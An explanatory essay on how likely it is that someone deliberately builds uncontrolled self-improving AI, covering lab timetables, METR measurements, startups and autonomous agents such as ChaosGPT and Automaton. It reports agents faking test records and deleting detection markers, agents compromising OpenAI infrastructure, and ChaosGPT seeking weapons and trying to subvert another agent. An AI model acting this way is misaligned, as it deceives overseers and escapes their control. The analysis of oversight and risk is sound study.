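# Who might deliberately build uncontrolled self-improving AI, and how likely it is

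## What it means to pursue uncontrolled self-improvement on purpose

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design better machines than any person could, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Those machines could then design still better ones. He wrote that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

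After decades of speculation about self-improving AI, companies now use their own models to build the next ones, and some people want to push this practice until humans have little or no part in it. How likely someone is to do that deliberately and without control depends a good deal on what "deliberately" and "without control" mean.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same, and so on. Companies disagree about how much AI must contribute for the process to count as RSI. In September 2026, the Associated Press compared how companies used the term, in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some counted any feedback from AI into the next model, while others counted only AI that does the job by itself. RSI in the looser sense has existed for years,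 since engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP. In the strict sense, called full RSI, AI chooses the research directions, runs the work and judges the results, and no step needs a human.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 research papers on the subject, mainly by who or what decides that a change is an improvement. In what they call "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed outside test, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, and has nothing left to gain once it passes. A system that can also rewrite the test, and so change what counts as better, has no such stopping point. Nearly all the papers concern the bounded kind, but Chen, Wang and Qu warn that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose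 to publish, which hides the most advanced work.

Open-ended search is a related idea, inspired by evolution, in which a program repeatedly generates variants and keeps some of them, with no fixed final goal. The variants might be harmless things like drawings or game levels, but they might also be AI agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, meaning the code, tools and instructions that let the model act. Editing the scaffold doesn't require retraining the model, so it is the easiest place for a self-modifying program to start.

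### Four questions about control

None of these definitions settles whether anyone is in charge. Control is a matter of degree, which we can judge in any project by asking who sets the goal, who approves changes, who understands the results, and who can stop the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient case for these questions because it has published unusually detailed figures about its own research.

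People at Anthropic still set the goals. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described choosing problems and judging which results to trust as the area where humans keep an advantage for now.

Approval is more mixed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system, which reads the records afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. This screening looks for dangerous behaviour, and engineers review code separately. But Favaro and Clark wrote that human code review had already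 become a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Chen and colleagues distinguish projects where a person reviews each change from those where people audit outcomes and decide what to deploy. Anthropic appears to be moving towards the second kind.

The evidence on whether people can understand automated research is thinner and less reassuring. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Toner and colleagues expected automated research to leave fewer records that humans can read and less time to read them, and competition to make both problems worse. Favaro and Clark quote an anonymous Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

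Anthropic can halt its own work and has recently made a point of doing so. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of its next big training run from November to January and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's word that these pauses work.

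Self-improvement is uncontrolled in the fullest sense when its owners run it so that no human approves the changes, understands them well enough to object, or can reliably stop the process. Many developers give up only some of this control. For example, a programmer who leaves an agent rewriting its own scaffold on a laptop overnight approves none of the changes and may understand little by morning, but chose the goal and can turn the laptop off.

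### Three intentions

"On purpose" is slippery too, because people with very different aims can take the same steps.

Some people may want to lose control of an AI system. A successionist, who thinks it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, might build an agent that rewrites and copies itself, then release it so that nobody could recall it. Several participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop raised a version of this worry, that malicious actors might deliberately cultivate harmful goals in an AI system. With little human oversight left, the system might then use automated research to pursue those goals. Toner and colleagues marked this as one of the more speculative risks.

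Others want AI to improve itself autonomously and accept that humans may lose control of it. Among the heads of large AI companies, Elon Musk comes closest to this position. He said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. In the remarks the Associated Press reported, he attached no safety condition to those dates, but he also did not say he would accept losing control, so placing him in this group is an inference.

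Others want speed and believe control will hold. Amodei is a clear example. In the November essay he wrote that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Meanwhile, Anthropic is handing more and more of its research to Claude. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to take this position, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise everyone's standards. Mowshowitz thinks the best current standards are woefully inadequate.

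OpenAI is harder to place because its position can fairly be read either as belief that control will hold or as acceptance that it may not. In September 2026, it said that it did not know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" and could not assume that safety work would keep pace. It also said that going ahead must depend on preserving human control, while it continued working towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

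Most of the disagreement about likelihood is about who counts as pursuing uncontrolled self-improvement on purpose, so two people could agree on every fact and still give estimates of 1% and 95%. If only people who want to lose control count, the likelihood depends on a small number of individuals and whether any of them can get serious resources. If the definition also covers anyone who automates AI research quickly while believing they will keep control, several of the world's richest companies already qualify, and the probability is close to one.

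Deliberate pursuit is better defined by knowledge. It means knowingly starting or continuing an uncontrolled process, whether loss of control is the aim or an accepted risk. An executive who sincerely expects to keep control and turns out to be wrong has had an accident. If that executive learns that nobody can review the changes any longer and continues anyway, the pursuit becomes deliberate. The overloaded code reviewers at Anthropic suggest that this moment might look ordinary, with a manager choosing between a slower schedule and a less thorough review.

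### How far the loop has closed

Judging how near that moment is requires separating carrying out research from choosing what to research. On carrying it out, Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality.

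Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models of production, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, which Favaro and Clark only partly support. They report that many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

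Experiments show the same strength in execution. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself.

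A harder test came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, this was bounded work, a very strong performance on a test that somebody else had set.

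The evidence that models can choose good next steps is weaker. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But this sample favored the models because it included only moments when the person had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the person's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

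Favaro and Clark describe three ways AI development could go. Progress might stall for lack of new ideas, chips or electricity, though today's abilities would still spread through the economy. They think this is unlikely. AI might instead automate most of the development work while humans still set directions and judge results, which is where they think Anthropic is heading. Or AI might reach full recursive self-improvement, after which the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the pace, and people would mostly check the work. Even in the second case, the slowest remaining human step limits the overall speed, so a company in a hurry always has a reason to remove that step.

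In September 2026 Anthropic added a running measure of AI's role in its own research. Using internal records such as Slack messages, it graded the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share was 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a close collaborator. None of the measured work reached full autonomy, at which a system would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with no human involved. Anthropic graded itself, and the 26% figure doesn't measure how much the remaining human steps matter, but the rise from 1% in about five months is still hard to dismiss.

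There is outside evidence on the separate question of whether all this makes the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff examined internal benchmark scores and data on training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews.

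METR's main measurement compares how fast Claude models' scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

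METR's estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may understate how capable its older models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

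Anthropic keeps buying more compute, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI supplied about 0.8 of the increase. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In polls, staff reported that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs of this.

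Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that full disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the company deciding what the public can check. METR also listed its own doubts, noting that benchmarks reward tasks that are easy to verify, that Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing their maximum scores, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

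The finding bears on Anthropic's promises. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

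It is much less clear how soon full RSI might follow. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. The pace can double while people still choose every direction, and for now people at Anthropic still choose most of them.

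### What a serious attempt needs

A serious attempt at uncontrolled self-improvement requires three conditions. First, someone must have a motive, either a wish to lose control or a wish for something else strong enough to make the risk acceptable. Second, they must have the means, which are capable models, money, compute, and people or agents who know how to use them. Third, no one stops them, perhaps because no one notices, no one has the authority, or those with the authority would rather let the attempt continue. If any condition is missing, the attempt fails or stays small, so an estimate of its likelihood has to multiply the probabilities of all three.

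At present, the people who want to build uncontrolled self-improving AI mostly lack the means to do so. An individual successionist, who wants AI to replace humanity, has little more than a laptop. The companies with the data centres say they intend to keep control, and for now they are also best placed to stop themselves.

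## Companies that set out to build self-improving AI

Large companies have the clearest stated plans to automate AI research, and some of those plans include dates. In February 2026 Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI agents able to build their own next versions were an explicit milestone for every frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the strongest in the world). He expected nearly all of this work to happen out of public view. Some of it has since become public, because OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on it and several startups work on nothing else.

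### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI has the most specific schedule. In autumn 2025 it set two targets, an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. In the original statement, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, OpenAI called these dates plausible but did not promise to meet them. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached the first target and was making strong progress toward the second.

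OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision (Fortune, 2026). Choosing the questions seems to be the part of full RSI that is furthest off. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., RAND Corporation, October 2026) reported that no system disclosed by then set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

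OpenAI's more recent descriptions of the 2028 system imply more human control, but the date has not changed. In March 2026 Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as aiming for a "fully automated AI researcher". By September OpenAI was describing a researcher that would work under human supervision, and in November it added that publishing figures on recursive self-improvement (RSI) did not mean it intended to pursue full RSI.

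People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. But people are quickly becoming less involved in individual tasks. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

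It is harder to tell how well OpenAI's researchers still understand what their agents do. By mid-October, more than a tenth of the researchers were running at least 16 agents at once, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Nobody can read much of what 16 agents produce in a day. But the main ideas still come mostly from people. Staff working on safety and post-training, the later stage in which a model learns how to behave, credited humans with every key idea behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training, the earlier and larger stage, said they had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted that this would last.

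OpenAI has shown that it can pause some of its work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a training service. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it further restricted Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute (processing power) used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, and the extra work on those offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI published these figures and concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where freed compute goes. A company can evidently halt one model while its research as a whole continues at nearly the same scale.

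### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

In October 2026, Google's leaders began to speak about recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something under way. On 14 October Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and he expected RSI to speed them up further over the next twelve months. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog, collected both remarks.

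Both men were describing RSI in the looser sense. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had said in September that the term need not mean a model changing its own code or parameters. Models can also help by writing code, designing experiments or finding better algorithms. The gains from each step may be small. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. Google says AlphaEvolve improved one calculation routine used to train the Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%.

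On 30 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he credited recursive self-improvement with the recent jump in Gemini's abilities and said Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. This commitment is general and leaves out who approves a change that an AI proposes and what would make Google stop.

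Anthropic has published more than Google about who does what, and its expected dates have moved closer. Co-founder Jack Clark had favored 2028 as the year for full RSI, but in October he switched to 2027 after new results on how well AI chooses experiments. The company has also reversed its August position on its two-years-in-one threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and what it expects of its next models. It says only that it is evaluating the implications.

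Elon Musk has given the earliest date of any company head, predicting full automation at xAI no later than 2027. Microsoft's stated goal is different. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote in 2025 that he wants a "humanist superintelligence" that works within limits, rather than an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy, according to the Los Angeles Times. In June, after Anthropic said that its Mythos model was edging closer to RSI, South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap. A company's wish to match a rival's abilities doesn't show how much supervision it would keep once it had them.

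### Startups built around the loop

Self-improvement startups are young companies whose declared product or method is AI that improves AI. They exist to pursue self-improvement, whereas large labs treat it as a way to make better products.

Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in 2026 with more than $650 million from investors. Its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, called self-improving AI the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. The company plans to begin with AI that improves AI, then extend the approach to other sciences. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-founder formerly at Google DeepMind, borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it. Recursive wants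 to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method.

Most labs worry that people will lose track of what their systems discover, but Recursive thinks this is already happening and treats human limits as the obstacle to remove. Its founders also want the AI to pose its own research questions, so people would set only the broadest goal. The company has not made public how it would approve changes or stop the system. In the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) found the founders guarded about their methods. The Decoder noted that Recursive had published no concrete technical results when it launched.

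Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to found Mirendil, which wants to sell other organisations an AI that does an AI researcher's job, from designing experiments to running the next round of training. The big labs run this kind of loop in-house, and their terms of service stop outsiders from copying it (Dina 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). Neyshabur gives the example of a university biology lab building a model of drug targets without a machine-learning team. The lab would choose the problem and could presumably cancel the work. But a customer without machine-learning staff would have nobody able to check how the model had changed, and a platform with many customers would spread the decision to stop among many people.

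Other companies apply the idea to different parts of AI development. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who used to work at DeepMind, founded Ricursive Intelligence to have AI design the chips that the next generation of AI will run on. That loop should be easier to supervise, since a factory has to make each chip before anyone can use it. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, aims to build AI that learns from its own experience rather than from human data. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has set up an RSI Lab. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), an industry report, says that four prominent computing researchers left Google in August 2026 to automate the scientific method. The report describes all these ventures as a new class of company, betting that a closed loop will reach superintelligence faster than a smarter model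 would.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, co-founded Recursive, a company devoted to RSI, but he is more cautious about dates than some people at the big labs. He told *Der Spiegel* in July 2026 that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher falls within the first of those periods, though that researcher would work under supervision and so isn't quite what Clune was forecasting.

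### How an open-ended system improves itself

Clune says open-ended search works rather like science. A researcher checks whether the data support a hypothesis and uses the answer to choose the next experiment. An open-ended algorithm does the same with its own code, and looks for harder problems as it goes.

The best public example from Clune's own work is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune and researchers at Sakana AI, described in a 2025 paper of that name. The "Gödel" half of the name goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who more than 20 years ago proposed a machine that would rewrite its code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are extremely hard to construct. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes do with trial and error, in a cycle that works like this:

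1. The program keeps an archive of agents. At the start it holds one simple coding agent, a language model with a few tools for running commands and editing files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, partly at random. Agents with high scores have better odds, as do those with few offspring so far, but every agent keeps some chance.
3. The parent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks, decides what to improve and edits its own code. The edited copy is its child.
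4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems with automatic marking.
5. If the child can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive with its score, even when that score is lower than the parent's. Then the cycle starts again.

The search is open-ended because it keeps the weaker children. A program that always built on its best agent could get stuck, because some useful changes help only after several others. The agent that ended up best descended from some that had scored worse than their own parents.

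The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source software. The score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. The researchers also tried two reduced versions, one in which the agent making the changes never improved and one that kept no archive. Both did worse, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed. Stronger models have long since passed 50%, so the result now matters mainly as a demonstration of the method.

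The self-improvement was also limited. The program changed only the scaffold, not the model. People chose the benchmark, and the agents had no authority to replace it. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the work was bounded, even though the search had no fixed end.

Later researchers have loosened some of these limits. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), a group that included Schmidhuber selected parents by their descendants' performance instead of their own scores. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents rewrite the procedure that produces the changes, part of which agents could not alter before. According to Playtech.ro, Google DeepMind's Dream-RSI turns records of agents' earlier searches into simulators, where an agent can try thousands of search strategies without repeating every costly experiment. Each of these steps automates more of the search, though people still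 define what counts as success.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents with time limits in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from other systems, and let them change only their own code. Nobody approved each edit in advance, but the archive recorded every change, so people could trace an agent's ancestry. Some agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run, and wrote false records of the results. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, one agent removed the markers they used to detect the false records, although its instructions had told it not to touch the markers. It scored perfectly without solving the problem. The researchers caught it by reading the record of its changes.

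On the four questions of control, people gave up only approval. They set the goal, kept a readable history and could shut everything down. This is sensible for 80 rounds on one benchmark. The cheating agent shows why people need to read the history, which becomes difficult when thousands of agents work at once.

### Supervision or a gamble

The companies defend this work by saying that people still supervise it and that it will make AI safer. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also do safety research and help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It has promised to slow or stop if it finds that it can't make a system safe enough, and cites the July pause as proof that it means this.

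Jacob Coxon does not think this kind of supervision is enough. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, most recently on pre-training (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). RSI was his main reason for leaving. He predicted that the resulting systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power and resources (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

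Coxon suggested a fairly modest remedy, in which Anthropic and OpenAI would begin by agreeing on restrictions on RSI, with wider international agreements perhaps to follow. Anthropic replied that it had always acknowledged the dangers as well as the benefits of AI. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the company also wants legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate, which overlaps a good deal with what Coxon asked for. They disagree mostly about what to do before such an agreement exists. Coxon thinks the companies should not be racing in the meantime, while Anthropic is carrying on.

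Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that automating AI research was probably the worst idea in human history. Helen Toner of the Georgetown center said in March that the world's richest companies trying to do this deserved "a 'what the fuck' reaction".

Some of the unease comes from people who have worked at these companies. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, says staff there once regarded recursive self-improvement as dangerous, but it later became the company's central development goal as it tried to catch up with Anthropic, according to HeadTopics' *耳を疑った……元OpenAI"中の人"が暴露する「AI競争」の裏側*. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on societal impacts, told TIME that warning about AI while building it could feel like "speaking out of both sides of our mouths". *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive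 Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in October, starts from the same contradiction, that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about self-improving AI while working to build it.

Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers at leading labs and universities and described the results in his newsletter, The Attack Surface. Twenty of the researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since this concern is so common among researchers, the companies that employ them are probably aware of it.

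The evidence therefore supports Coxon's claim that the companies know the danger. But to be deliberately pursuing uncontrolled self-improvement, they must also start or continue a process that nobody can properly review or stop, and the evidence for that is weaker. OpenAI stopped some of its training in July, and people there and at Anthropic still choose most research directions. So far, the companies have knowingly accepted a growing chance that they will have to choose between control and speed. That may well be a gamble, though they can still stop.

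### Is it marketing?

Other critics think the talk of RSI is inflated. On the day of OpenAI's September announcement, Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI" (Willison, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, and the industry has long treated it as a distant and flexible goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result, and that most of the company's evidence concerned how much it spent on agents.

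Calling a product self-improving also attracts money, and a startup that does so can raise hundreds of millions of dollars before it has published anything. Even *Beyond Superintelligence*, which takes these companies seriously, tries to separate genuine recursive self-improvement from marketing.

Some researchers have technical doubts. John Thickstun of Cornell told the Associated Press that efforts to have AI train and improve other AI had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI, spoke to *Der Spiegel* in June when he was about to join OpenAI. He thinks the main gap is verification, since an AI that can't tell whether its latest change is good may stall after one round. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, expects the labs' current approach to self-improvement to run into fundamental limits,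 and has started a company to build a different kind of AI.

OpenAI's own figures give the sceptics some support. By October, agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per day, up from half a workday earlier. Yet on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated from late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index, but on this measure, an elevenfold increase in agent labour has so far brought a modest gain in the speed of improvement.

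However, METR, which has no product to sell, found a much larger speed-up at Anthropic. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its own safety rules, the first model it had released with that rating, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The Random Archivist reports that in one test the model cut the time needed to train a small language model by 43% on average. OpenAI's claims about self-improvement bring obligations, and companies that only wanted publicity would have little reason to give themselves extra safety work.

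Field thinks the industry has every incentive to exaggerate and has long done so, but that RSI is no longer safe to dismiss as promotion. Exaggeration would also weaken the forecasts more than the evidence of intent. A company that overstates its progress towards an automated researcher may still be spending heavily to build one, and Recursive would still have its $650 million and its stated aim even if its method failed.

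## Individuals who release self-improving agents without supervision

Individuals and small groups have a tiny fraction of the money that Recursive or OpenAI can spend, but some have been much quicker to give up supervision. Since 2023, people have released agents with instructions to run indefinitely, earn enough to cover their own costs, or rewrite their code. These agents have earned very little so far, and most depend on companies that could switch them off.

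In an early case from April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT was a free program that let a language model split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with web searches, saved files and help from other AI agents. The user's version, ChaosGPT, did not improve itself, but it ran in a "continuous" mode with no stopping point short of success. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it searched for the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear device called the Tsar Bomba, and tried to enlist another agent in its research. The other agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried and failed to trick it into ignoring its programming, then went back to searching. Its only effect on the world was two tweets, posted to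 an account with 19 followers.

The user may have been joking. VICE's writer found the video funny, though someone on the project's chat server did not. Either way, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* saw the episode as an example of the "unilateralist's curse". Once many people have access to an AI that can cause severe harm, only one of them has to ask for that harm. ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do any damage, but it took very little time for someone to ask an AI to cause harm.

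### Automaton

On 18 February 2026 Sigil Wen, the founder of a small venture called Conway Research, released a free program named Automaton. The published description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes the program as a "self-improving, self-replicating, sovereign AI agent" with "No human operator required."

Each agent starts with its own cryptocurrency wallet and a first instruction from the person who launches it. It then repeatedly reads its current state, including its balance and history, reasons about what to do, acts through tools such as a command line or a payment, and observes the result. While it runs, it can edit its own source code, install new tools and rewrite a file that describes its identity. An agent with spare money can start a copy of itself, fund the copy's wallet and write its first instruction.

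An agent must pay to run, and it halts when its balance reaches zero. As the balance falls, the program moves the agent to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, then cuts the agent's thinking to a minimum while it looks for income. Wen compares this to physics, since computing power is never free.

Automaton also has a constitution of three laws, which every copy inherits. The first forbids harm, including fraud and breaking into other systems, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires it to earn its living through honest work. The third forbids deception but lets the agent hide its reasoning and strategy from strangers. The program bars the agent from editing these laws, records every other change, and lets the agent's creator inspect the records.

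It is therefore an overstatement to say that an automaton has "no human operator". The person who launches it sets its goal and can read its history, though nobody approves its changes in advance. Conway Research could probably stop most of the agents. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* explains that the agent's code is open but the services that keep it running are not. Conway's servers pass its requests to AI models, process its payments and supply the machines it runs on. Making copies gives an automaton little protection from being shut down while the copies depend on the same servers.

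COAI Research, a group that studies AI safety, argues in *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* that written laws do not make an agent safe. Words such as "harm" and "genuine value" need judgment, and an agent clever enough to follow the laws could also interpret them in its own favour. The agent's code also enforces the ban on editing the laws, and the agent can change much of that code. COAI Research worries most about the rule that an agent must pay or stop, because an agent about to run out of money has the strongest reason to bend the rules. The group thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm.

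Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the whole aim. In a reply to Wen, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he wrote that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. By this he meant giving people fewer chances to see what an AI is doing and correct it. He thought this mostly produced worthless content today, but would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster once AI became powerful.

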